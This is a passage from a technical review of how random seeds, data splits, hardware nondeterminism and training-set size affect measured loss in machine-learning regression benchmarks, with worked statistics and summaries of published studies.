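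Changing one source of randomness at a time requires a separate seed for each source. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one generator, so a new seed changes the initial weights, the order of the training cases and the dropout pattern together.

### The 2021 study of five tasks

Bouthillier and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used five deep-learning tasks. Three were classification (one of images, two of text), one was image segmentation, which labels every pixel, and one was regression, in which a small network predicts how strongly a protein fragment binds to an immune-system protein. Even for the regression task, they plotted the results as area under the curve, which measures how well the predictions rank the cases, instead of squared loss.

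For each source, they trained 200 times with everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew bootstrap samples for training and tested on cases outside the sample. To vary the tuning, they ran each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

Changing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training cases. Tuning caused about as much variance as the initial weights on average, although researchers rarely repeat tuning in their papers.

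Resampling the data changes the training set and the test cases at once, so the ranking doesn't show which of the two causes the variance. On the three classification tasks, the spread from resampling was close to what a binomial formula predicts from the size of the test set alone. Much of the data variance in those tasks was therefore probably noise from the test set, which a larger test set would reduce. The study is good evidence against relying on one split, but weaker evidence that the training-set component $\sigma_T^2$ is larger than the seed component $\sigma_S^2$.

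### Randomising several sources at once

Bouthillier and colleagues also asked how best to estimate the average loss with limited compute. Their ideal estimate repeats the whole procedure each time, with a new split, new seeds and new tuning. A hundred repetitions took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and reusing the chosen settings for all 100 runs took 21 hours, or 51 times less. But those runs are correlated because they all depend on the same tuning result, so the variance of their average stays above some minimum however many runs are added, as with repeated splits of one dataset.

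They tried three versions of the cheap estimate and compared the precision of each with that of the ideal one.

| What changes between the 100 runs | Equivalent number of ideal repetitions |
|---|---|
| Initial weights only | 2 at best |
| Data only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Changing more sources makes individual results more scattered but their average more precise, because a frozen source never averages out.

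The 51-fold saving in compute time applies only where the faster estimate is as good as 100 ideal repetitions. This happened only on the protein task, the one regression problem, and Bouthillier and colleagues suspect this was because tuning contributed little variance there. One ideal repetition takes about 10.7 hours, so two take about as long as the entire faster estimate. Where the faster estimate was only as good as two ideal repetitions, it saved almost no time. Changing all the seeds and the split, instead of the initial weights alone, is still advisable because it needs no extra training.

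Eve and colleagues confirmed that changing the split helps in a simulated regression task with 100 training cases. They compared 20 fits on one fixed split, each with a new seed, with 20 fits on 20 random splits. New splits reduced the standard deviation of the test-data noise by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every method they tried. For ridge regression, 20 fits on a fixed split were no better than one, while 20 fits on new splits were equivalent to using a test set 3.9 times as large. For a random-feature model, 20 fits were equivalent to using a test set 2.3 times as large with a fixed split and 9.3 times as large with new splits.

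They also found that when a random search chose the settings of a neural network, 51 of 20,000 fits had a test error more than ten times the median. A small experiment would probably miss these failures, because 20 such fits would have only about a 5% chance of including even one.

### What regression studies have measured

Most published measurements for regression vary only the seed, on one dataset with fixed splits. The spread across seeds differs widely between methods. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), a network that predicts insurance claims had a mean test loss of 0.28939 over five seeds and a standard deviation of 0.00021, less than 0.1% of the mean. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), networks that solve equations from physics had standard deviations of 2% to 17% of the mean error over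 ten seeds.

The spread between seeds can differ even between two versions of the same model. *E2Former-V3* (2026) presents a network that predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. On one dataset, two extra seeds of the standard version differed by 0.5% in energy error, while two extra seeds of a faster version differed by 12%. The original run of each version lay outside the range of its two extra seeds on both energy and force. This isn't surprising, because a third random draw falls outside the range of the first two with probability 2/3. A range from two seeds is therefore a poor guide to the next run. Running more seeds can be impractical, though. On the larger dataset, it would have taken over 30,000 GPU-hours.

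When two methods perform similarly, the choice of seed can determine which one appears better. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) compares two sets of input features for predicting how similar two mixtures of odours smell. Both were used with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. With five seeds on the same five splits, the better feature set changed from seed to seed, and the two average errors differed by 0.04%. The paper rightly warns against treating the 25 results as independent.

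The largest study of seeds is *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026). It covers 186 experiments in image classification and time-series forecasting, which is a regression task, each run with 100 seeds. The results were often skewed or heavy-tailed, particularly in forecasting, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues had found roughly Gaussian results on most of their tasks. Unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common in forecasting as in image classification. A model's average performance did not reliably predict how often it failed, so three or five seeds can miss rare failures, just as a few training sets can.

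On small datasets the choice of split can matter more than the seed. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) tests whether adding features of a molecule's 3D shape improves predictions. On a dataset of 642 molecules, the features raised the error by 18% in an experiment with three random splits, but lowered it by 13.5% in the main experiment, which used ten seeds and splits that keep structurally similar molecules together. The paper attributes the increase to an unlucky split and the small training set, since the features helped only with more than about 440 molecules. The two experiments also split the data by different rules, so chance may not explain the whole reversal.

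Few regression papers change the split and the seed separately. *Unified Learning of Interatomic Potentials and Electronic Hamiltonians* (2025) used three replicates, each with a new split and a new seed. This is a sensible way to estimate an average, but the results can't show how much each source contributed. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists reporting results from a single split and a single seed among the field's recurring faults.

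Studies outside regression separate the two, and they mostly agree with the 2021 ranking. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), which covers a retrieval task, changing the held-out problems moved the score by 11 points, and retraining moved it by 1.5. The researchers separated these effects by accident. They meant to use three different splits, but with 5 to 10 problems per domain, two of their three seeds held out the same problems. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), a classification study, the standard deviation was 0.012 across data folds and 0.005 across case orders.

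The clearest exception is the noise-free regression experiment by Yen and colleagues, in which the initial weights often mattered more than the training set. It is still unclear whether the same happens on ordinary noisy regression data.

### Hardware nondeterminism

Two runs with identical data and seeds can still differ. A GPU does many additions in parallel, and the order in which it combines them can change from run to run, which changes the rounding. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that the difference in one operation was only 0.003% in a test, but that training amplifies it. Coakley and Gundersen describe an experiment from the same work in which changing one weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent led to substantially different performance. Researchers can't control the rounding noise with a seed. They can only switch it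 off, which usually slows training.

The amount of variance that GPU nondeterminism causes differs between studies. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained image classifiers with fixed initial weights and case order. The standard deviation of the test loss was still more than 80% of what it was when those also varied. In *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021), 12 initialisations of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, gave a loss of 0.0074 ± 0.00074 with the fast, nondeterministic GPU routines on and 0.0079 ± 0.0012 with them off, so changing the initial weights alone was enough to produce the spread.

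*Where the Error Lives* (2026) reports that retraining a network that predicts fluid pressure, with the same seed but on a cloud platform, changed one error measure by 0.10 percentage points and another by 0.51. Prediction also adds noise. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) measures how many steps networks can simulate turbulence before the simulation goes wrong. On GPUs, this number varied by 3% to 11% between runs of the same evaluation, depending on the definition of failure.

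Bouthillier and colleagues found that results differed between GPU models, and that their regression task was sensitive to the type of CPU. To isolate the other sources of variance, they had to restrict each task to specific hardware, so hardware was also held fixed. Someone who reruns their code with the same seed on another machine may get a different loss.

### Why the shares don't add up

The variance of losses, like that of predictions, can include interactions between sources. If sources A and B interact, the total variance is $V_A+V_B+V_{AB}$, where $V_{AB}$ is the interaction term. Varying A alone gives $V_A+V_{AB}$ on average, and varying B alone gives $V_B+V_{AB}$, so the two measurements sum to $V_{AB}$ more than the total.

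*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of a language model's loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the case order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Squaring these, changing only the initial weights gives 86% of the total variance, and changing only the order gives 77%. Both percentages include the interaction, so their sum of 163% counts it twice, and the interaction is about 63% of the total. That leaves 23% for the initial weights on their own and 14% for the order. These figures are rough because each standard deviation comes from only five models, but they fit the idea that any small change sends training down a different path.

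*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar result for a generative image model. Varying only the training noise, the initial weights or the data order produced 77%, 67% and 51% of the full standard deviation, respectively. The three variances add up to 129% of the total. However, after 24 retrainings with every seed fixed, the paper concluded that numerical noise was not driving the variation.

Even if a paper reports that initialisation explains 86% of the variance, fixing the initial weights may remove much less. In the language-model example, it would remove only 23%.

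The spread measured by varying one source can also depend on the values at which everything else is fixed. In the medical study, the standard deviation across folds was 0.012 with a random case order and 0.031 with a fixed ordering rule, which the paper interprets as an interaction. But each standard deviation comes from only three folds, so even if the true spreads were equal, a ratio at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Few studies repeat a one-source experiment at several settings of everything else.

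A crossed design, which trains a model with every seed on every training set, separates interactions between seed and data from their individual effects. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) uses this design to train AI agents with eight seeds on each of three draws of training data. The persistent effect of the seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance on all three tasks. The draw of data accounted for 16% to 22% on the two easier tasks and 48% on the hardest. On one of the easier tasks, over half of the variance remained after accounting for the separate effects of the seed and the data draw.

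Each source's share of the variance also depends on the training-set size. In the earlier least-squares example, with 10 inputs and 200 test cases, the training set accounts for 78% of the variance of the test loss at 31 training cases but only 16% at 111. The sources may therefore rank differently at different training-set sizes.

### Reporting the best of several runs

Some researchers train with m seeds and report the lowest loss. That loss estimates the expected minimum over m runs, not G(n), and the expected minimum falls as m grows.

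If the losses are independent Gaussian draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min]=\mu-c_m\sigma,\qquad c_m=m\int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{m-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The constant $c_m$ is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

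If a method's test loss has a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds, the lowest loss from ten seeds is about 1.35 on average. Reporting that loss makes the method appear about 10% better, on average, than a rival that has the same distribution of losses but was run only once.

Part of the apparent gain isn't real even for the selected predictor. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.10 combines a spread of 0.06 in R with test-data noise of 0.08 that differs between runs. Only 36% of the variance reflects real differences between predictors, so the expected R of the selected predictor is 1.50 − 0.36 × 0.154, or about 1.44. The reported 1.35 is about 0.1 too low for that predictor.

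The four physics problems from the neural-operator paper show how close the formula comes in practice. Errors are in per cent, over ten seeds.

| Problem | Mean error | Standard deviation | Expected best of ten | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation, one type of boundary | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Poisson equation, mixed boundary | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Elasticity, steel | 9.10 | 0.18 | 8.82 | 8.64 |
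| Elasticity, rubber | 13.1 | 0.31 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

Reporting only the best run on the first problem would have lowered the error by a third.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classification network with 10,000 seeds. The mean accuracy was 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the best and worst seeds reached 90.83% and 89.01%. Many in the field would treat a gap of 1.8 points as a publishable improvement. Picard was more concerned that favorable seeds are selected unintentionally, because researchers also try new seeds when they repeatedly change and retrain a model, and conferences then select among thousands of such results.

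Running each method once is not a reliable way to compare them. In simulations based on their five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and indicated an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none.

Choosing a seed by validation loss is a legitimate form of tuning. "Train ten times and keep the run with the lowest validation loss" is then a method with its own G(n), and it takes ten times as much compute to train. To estimate that G(n), a researcher has to repeat all ten runs and the selection on each new training set.

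### Seed stability through bagging

Another way to deal with seeds is to make the method less sensitive to them. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) defines seed stability and gives a guarantee. With targets scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a method is (ε, δ)-stable on a given training set if, for every test input, two random seeds give predictions that differ by ε or more with probability at most δ.

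Their remedy is a form of bagging called subbagging. It draws V random subsamples of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of the cases, trains the method on each with a new seed, and averages the V predictions. Let $v^2$ be the largest variance, over the test inputs, of a single subsample's prediction, and let k be the number of test inputs. The averaged method is (ε, δ)-stable if

$$V\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\left(4v^2+\frac{2}{3}\epsilon\right)$$

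The formula comes from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to be from its mean. It assumes only that the method's predictions lie between 0 and 1. Then $v^2$ is at most 1/4, so a sufficient number of subsamples can be calculated in advance.

With ε = δ = 0.1, the worst case is 320 subsamples for one test input and 1,057 for 1,000 test inputs. Reducing ε to 0.01 with one test input raises it to about 30,000. An ε of 0.1 is rather loose, because it is a tenth of the range of the targets. If house prices in the training set run from 100,000 to 1,100,000, it allows predictions to differ by almost 100,000. However, the formula is conservative, since it gives 20 subsamples even for a method with no variance.

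Williams and Schuler tested bagging with 320 subsamples on a small network trained on 100 simulated cases with a yes-or-no outcome, using 1,000 seeds. Predictions on the test input differed by more than 0.1 for 75% of pairs of seeds without bagging and for none with it.

They also developed a version called adaptive cross-bagging for studies that use the predictions to estimate something else, such as the average effect of a treatment. It predicts each case using only models that weren't trained on that case, and adds subsamples until the final estimate is stable enough. With 100 cases and a tolerance of 0.01, it used a median of 396 subsamples and took about 20 seconds on a laptop. Averaging over 80 seeds with leave-one-out splitting was just as stable but took about 10 minutes.

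Hundreds of training runs are practical for small models like these but unrealistic for a network that takes days to train. Averaging usually improves accuracy with far fewer models than it needs to improve stability. In *Data-Efficient Construction of Material-Specific Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), averaging models trained on the same data with different seeds often reduced force errors by 10–20%, and two or three models gave most of the gain.

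The guarantee concerns one fixed training set. Another training set may still give quite different predictions, so a stable result can be wrong. The bagged method also has its own G(n), and each of its models trains on only part of the data, for example 200 of 300 cases if each subsample holds two thirds. Its expected loss may be lower or higher than the original method's, depending on whether averaging helps more than training on fewer cases hurts. A benchmark should list the bagged method at the full training-set size of 300, along with the compute used by all its training runs.

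## Repeated training at many training-set sizes

The ranking of two methods can change with the training-set size, as it did for the five-input and ten-input regressions. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 classification datasets. Estimating the whole curve takes many more training runs but also shows how the variance of the loss changes with n.

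### Estimating a learning curve

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the training-set sizes. Each is usually a fixed multiple of the one before, since ten extra cases matter more at n = 20 than at n = 2,000.
2. At each size, draw several training sets from a pool of cases and train the method on each with a new seed.
3. Measure every predictor's loss on cases outside its training set, and average the losses at each size.
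4. Calculate a standard error at each size from the spread of the losses there.

Training only once per size gives what Viering and Loog call an individual learning curve, which has no error bars and can rise simply because the training data drawn at one size was unlucky. They also recommend retuning the method for every training set, because the best settings often depend on n. Settings tuned at one size make the loss at the other sizes too high.

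The test cases can be one fixed set, or whatever is left in the dataset after drawing each training set. Using the leftovers puts every case to use, but the test set shrinks as the training set grows. A fixed set has the same noise at every training-set size, which tends to shift the whole curve up or down, so the curve's shape is more reliable than its height.

### Nested and independent training sets

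In a nested design, each training set contains all the smaller ones. The researcher shuffles the pool and trains on the first 100 cases, then the first 200, and so on. Training sets of neighbouring sizes share many cases, so the differences in loss between sizes are less noisy than with independently drawn sets. But unusual cases early in the shuffle remain in every later training set, so a single shuffle can give a smooth learning curve that is too high or too low. Error bars require repeating the procedure with several new shuffles.

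Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students follow the same nested protocol, each on three of 18 datasets, eight of which were regression tasks. The protocol fixed the seed that split the data, so everyone working on a dataset was meant to use the same training cases. The results still differed, because the students handled things like missing values differently. That spread doesn't include $\sigma_T^2$, because the protocol didn't redraw the training cases.

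Independent draws don't have this problem when the pool is large. Two random training sets of n cases from a pool of N share a fraction n/N of their cases on average. With a pool of 6,132, the overlap grows with n as follows.

| Training cases n | Share of cases in common | Separate training sets the pool could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% | 61 |
| 500 | 8% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 6 |
| 2,000 | 33% | 3 |

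Overlap between training sets makes the spread of the losses too small, as it does with repeated splits of one dataset. If each training case shifts R by its own small amount, the correlation between two values of R equals the fraction of cases their training sets share. With 50 training sets of 2,000 cases, the usual standard error is then about five times too small. For least squares under squared loss, R depends on the squares of the weight errors, so the correlation is roughly the square of the shared fraction, and the standard error is 2.6 times too small. Both figures ignore seed variation, which is independent between runs and reduces the underestimate.

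Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, avoid overlap by training on separate parts of the pool, for example four networks on four quarters. They have only one network at the full size, so they cannot measure spread there. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) has the same limitation with population register data. It uses 30 random subsamples at most sizes but only one at two and three million cases, and shows no confidence interval at those two sizes.

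### How the variance falls with n

For least squares with Gaussian inputs, the variance of R falls roughly as 1/n² once n is well above d. Hoiem and colleagues expect a different pattern for neural networks:

$$\mathrm{Var}(n)=\sigma_0^2+\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the variance from initialisation and optimisation, which is the same at every training-set size. The second is the variance from the choice of training cases, which shrinks as n grows. This form was checked against the average over many image classifiers. If it also holds in regression, seeds become the main source of variance between training runs at large n.

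Zhan and colleagues fitted a power law without the constant, $Cn^{-\alpha}$, to results from regression networks. For networks with Monte Carlo dropout, α was about 1.2 to 1.3 on three real datasets, so doubling n divided the variance by about 2.4. On simulated data with a nearly linear relationship, α was 2.3, close to the least-squares rate. Some of their other networks did not follow a power law.

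### Peaks in the variance

Zhan and colleagues used six regression datasets, four real and two simulated. One of the real ones, Kin8nm, belongs to the family of robot-arm datasets from Rasmussen's experiments, and another records demand for rental bikes in Seoul. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing. From the rest they drew 50 training sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 2,000, and on these they trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

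These networks predict a whole probability distribution for the target. The study scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the predicted probability that the target is at most z, and y is the true target, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

where the bracketed 1 equals one when z is at least y and zero otherwise. Lower is better. If the method puts all its probability on a single number, the CRPS is the absolute loss of that number. A Gaussian prediction with standard deviation 1, centred exactly on the target, scores 0.23, so the score also penalises unnecessary uncertainty.

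The networks that caused trouble output a mean and a noise level, both learned from the data. The table gives the average CRPS and its standard deviation over the 50 runs, alongside the same figures for dropout networks.

| n | Kin8nm, learned noise | Kin8nm, dropout | Seoul Bike, learned noise | Seoul Bike, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.84 ± 0.13 | 0.71 ± 0.10 |
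| 50 | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.36 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.48 | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.65 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.37 | 0.46 ± 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 ± 0.34 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.00 | 0.45 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.00 | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.00 |

Dropout networks improved smoothly as the training set grew. With learned noise, the standard deviation on Kin8nm rose to 0.34 at 500 training cases and then fell sharply. Zhan and colleagues focus on the variance, but the average loss also peaked, and it was slightly worse at 500 cases than at 10.

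They measure the risk of relying on a single run by its typical error relative to the 50-run mean. On Kin8nm at n = 500 this error was 40.4%, and only 14.0% of runs (7 of 50) fell within 10% of the mean, so the true chance of this could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. For Seoul Bike at n = 100 they report 93.6% and 5.9%. The 93.6% is doubtful, because a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.48 give a relative error of about 50%, which would still be very bad for a published result. Their worst-case errors for the other three methods on Seoul Bike are also too large for the means and standard deviations they list, but those for the other datasets are consistent.

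The study also suggests using the variance as a warning sign, since its rank correlation with the relative error was above 0.96 on every real dataset. But the relative error is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

The number of runs needed therefore depends on the training-set size. On Kin8nm at n = 500, reducing the standard error to 5% of the mean takes about 65 independent runs for the learned-noise network and one for the dropout network.

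### Why the peaks appear

Zhan and colleagues suspect the training objective. Networks with learned noise usually minimise the negative log-likelihood, which for a predicted mean μ and variance σ² is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The pull on the predicted mean μ towards y is (y − μ)/σ². When the network fits a case badly, it can lower its loss by raising σ², which weakens the pull on μ, so the bad fit persists. With an error of 2, the pull is 2 if σ is 1 but only 0.125 if σ is 4. The modified objective β-NLL, with β = 0.5, divides by σ instead of σ², which makes the pull 0.5 when σ is 4.

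With β-NLL, the variance fell steadily on all three datasets tested: Kin8nm, Tetouan (electricity consumption in a Moroccan city) and Seoul Bike. On Kin8nm, a power law explained 95% of the variation in log variance, up from 16%. Training for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 500 raised that share only to 51%. This is good evidence that the objective contributes to the peaks, though the experiment can't show why they occur at particular sizes.

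On Kin8nm at n = 500, most of the learned-noise runs probably failed, rather than the small number of unusually poor runs that Zhan and colleagues suggest could inflate the variance. The 50 runs had a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.34, so by Cantelli's inequality at most about a third of them can have scored 0.35 or lower, and even 0.35 is worse than the dropout network's average of 0.24.

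The opposite happened with Bayes by Backprop on a protein dataset. At n = 200 its average score was 2.50 with a standard deviation of 14.09, compared with averages of 0.58 at n = 100 and 0.45 at n = 500. One run out of 50 with a score near 100 would produce almost exactly the mean and standard deviation seen at n = 200.

### What the study leaves unmeasured

Every repetition used a new training set and a new initialisation, so the results can't separate $\sigma_T^2$ from $\sigma_S^2$. The paper's term "single-seed" error is misleading because part of the error may come from the training set.

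Two of its results give some evidence that the training set matters. One variant trained ten networks per training set and kept the one with the best validation score. If two runs in three failed on Kin8nm purely because of the seed, all ten would fail on fewer than one training set in fifty, but the variance still did not fall steadily with n. On Tetouan, combining five networks left the worst relative error at 80%, against 77% for one network, although averaging over seeds should have helped if seeds were the main problem. A crossed design, which runs every seed on every training set, would separate the two effects.

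Because the test set is fixed, the spread between runs does not include noise from the choice of test cases. For Kin8nm's 2,457 test cases, this noise is about 2% of the loss if we guess that the standard deviation of a single case's score is about equal to the mean score. That is negligible beside a 40% spread. But the dropout network's scores at n = 2,000 varied by less than 3% between runs, so there the unmeasured noise may be as large as the measured spread.

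Overlap between training sets affects the same end of the curve. Seoul Bike has the pool of 6,132 cases in the table above, so two of its training sets at n = 2,000 share about a third of their cases. For the simulated dataset with a pool of 3,500, the share is 57%. Overlap would make the spread look smaller, so it does not explain the peaks at 100 and 500 cases.

### How often more data raises the loss

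The largest systematic count of ill-behaved learning curves comes from classification. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) estimated learning curves for more than 20 methods on 72 curated datasets, with 25 repetitions per training-set size and sizes 9% apart. On 11% of the curves, the error rate rose significantly from one training-set size to a larger one. Including curves that violated diminishing returns, 14% were "ill-behaved".

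The rates were 1.5% for decision trees, 3% for random forests, 17% for a ridge classifier and 28% for neural networks. Rescaling the inputs helped the ridge classifier and the neural networks but few other methods. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so a tuned method might behave better.

Their significance test treats the 25 repetitions as independent, although they come from five test splits of one dataset, each with five further splits inside it. This probably exaggerates significance. Their strict correction for comparing so many pairs of sizes has the opposite effect.

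These rates may not carry over to regression. Classification methods often minimise a substitute for the error rate, and Viering and Loog explain that this mismatch can make the error rise with more data and never recover. Least squares scored by squared loss has no such mismatch, but they report proofs that expected loss can also rise with n for methods that minimise squared or absolute loss directly. These rises are separate from the least-squares peak near n = d.

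A dataset used in *Learning Learning Curves* (Turan, Tax and colleagues, 2025) shows how average loss can rise with more training data. The target is always 1. The input is 0.1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1 in the remaining case, and the method is least squares for a line through the origin. A training set without the rare case gives a slope of 10, which is perfect for the common cases and wrong by 9 on the rare one, so the expected squared loss R is 0.081. A training set with one rare case gives a lower slope, which worsens the predictions for all the common cases. With a few dozen training cases, the rare case is likely enough to appear, and affects the slope enough, to raise the average loss.

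| Training cases n | G(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.087 |
| 70 | 0.096 |
| Unlimited | 0.074 |

At n = 70, 93% of training sets contain no rare case, and these all have the same R. The other 7% have an R of about 0.3 or more. A small experiment would usually underestimate G(n), as with other rare failures.

Loss can also rise with n on ordinary regression data. In Ding's study, the error of ridge regression on California house prices rose briefly as n increased. The study used the same penalty at every size, which probably contributed, since tuning the penalty can remove such increases in some settings.

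### Extrapolating to larger training sets

Researchers often want the loss at a size they can't afford. They fit a formula to the measured part of the curve and extend it, most often a power law with a floor:

$$G(n)\approx a\,n^{-b}+c$$

Here c is the loss with unlimited data and b sets how fast the loss approaches c. The fit should give more weight to sizes with smaller variance. *SpiderNets* (2025), which predicts how much fear people feel at pictures of spiders, weights its fit this way, with 15 repetitions at each size and an exponential curve instead of a power law. Hoiem and colleagues set the weights with the variance formula above, because the spread of three or four runs is too unreliable to use directly. When they predicted the average error at 400 images per class from smaller sizes, their weighting reduced the typical prediction error from 1.26 to 0.85.

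Ding's students fitted power laws to 1,648 curves, and the fit explained more than 80% of the variation in 78% of them. That share was over 87% for tree ensembles but 48% for ridge regression and 24% for the lasso, which with a fixed penalty sometimes dropped every input at small n. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) emphasizes that the formula that best fits the measured sizes may not predict best beyond them.

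The exact losses of least squares with 10 inputs and noise variance 1 are known, so they can be used to test a power-law fit without sampling noise. The losses are 4.33, 2.00 and 1.50 at 14, 21 and 31 training cases. A power law through these three points has already leveled off at 1.35 by 111 cases, where the true value is 1.10, and so wrongly implies that more data would barely help. A power law through the values at 31, 51 and 111 cases predicts 1.04 at 1,011 cases, where the true value is 1.01. The first fit is worse because the early points lie on the slope of the peak near n = d, which has a different shape from the rest of the curve.

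With a common procedure described in *An imputation method for estimating the learning curve in classification problems* (2012), noise instead makes the predicted loss too low on average. The procedure cross-validates on subsamples, then fits a power law that can never rise with n. This constraint flattens noisy estimates that seem to rise but leaves those that fall too fast unchanged.

Viering and Loog conclude that no single formula suits all methods. The power law with a floor often did best in the studies they review, but in one study of decision trees an exponential had the lowest error on 64 datasets and the power law on 13. Medical researchers use extrapolation to decide how many patients to recruit, but *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes its accuracy as variable. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model*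 (2025) reports a more encouraging result for classifying chest X-rays, where the early slope of the curve correlated strongly with the final performance. The slope is therefore useful for ranking tasks, but it may not accurately predict performance on any one of them.

The largest test on regression is by Turan and colleagues, who generated 6,400 learning curves from simulated data, with 100 repetitions at every training-set size from 2 to 100. They used each extrapolation method to predict the loss at n = 100 from the first 10, 25 or 50 points of a curve. Fitted formulas diverged often enough that the researchers removed 9% of the test curves. Their own method, which borrows shapes from similar curves in a database, ranked best of six at all three lengths. When they deliberately gave it dissimilar curves, it fell to near the bottom with 50 points, so its success depends on having curves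 from similar problems.

An error in the fitted exponent also matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. Ding reports that the exponent varied by 14% between students who followed the same protocol. With b = 0.5, that variation would change the predicted gap above the floor by about 38% after a hundredfold extrapolation. Ding treats any extrapolation beyond ten times the largest measured size as unreliable. One of the fits, on a dataset of 1,000 cases, predicted that reaching its target error would take 2.8 billion cases.

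Even a short extrapolation can fail if the curve has a peak. On Kin8nm, the learned-noise network's average loss was between 0.62 and 0.81 at the six sizes up to 200 cases. A falling power law fitted to those sizes could not have predicted both the losses of 0.83 at 500 cases and 0.27 at 1,000. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) still lists extrapolation from the initial segment as a problem to solve.

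## What published regression benchmarks average over

Most benchmarks split fixed datasets instead of drawing fresh training sets. They differ in how many times they split the data and in what they keep the same across splits, so the figure after a ± sign means different things in different papers.

### What the protocols redraw

Many papers on Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights, follow a protocol used in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015). It uses ten regression datasets with 308 to 515,345 cases, known as the UCI datasets after a data archive at the University of California, Irvine. Hernández-Lobato and Adams randomly split each dataset into 90% for training and 10% for testing. They repeat this 20 times, except for the second-largest dataset, which they split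 five times, and the largest, which they split once. They report the average test root-mean-square error (RMSE) and its standard error, which can't be computed for the largest dataset because it has only one split. Their own method needs no tuning, but they tuned the two rival methods afresh on every split, trying 30 settings, so those results also average over tuning.

The test sets are small. Boston housing, which Rasmussen also used, has about 51 test cases per split, and about 12% of its cases appear in none of the 20 test sets.

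Later papers have kept the 20 splits but changed other parts of the protocol. *BALI* (2024) copies the results of four of its five rival methods from earlier papers. If those papers used different random splits, the comparisons are not paired, so the differences between methods are noisier. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) reuses the splits of an earlier paper and chooses each method's learning rate on the first split only. This saves 19 searches, but averaging over the splits does not reduce the variation from tuning. About 90% of the test cases in every other split were also available for tuning, though this leak is probably small because there are only six learning rates to choose from.

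Fischer, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) compiled CTR23, a suite of 35 regression datasets with ready-made splits, so that all users test on the same cases. According to the suite's description on the data-sharing site OpenML (Fischer, 2023, *OpenML-CTR23*), datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases get ten repeats of 10-fold cross-validation, and those with up to 10,000 get a single 10-fold cross-validation. Larger datasets get one split, with 33% of cases for testing.

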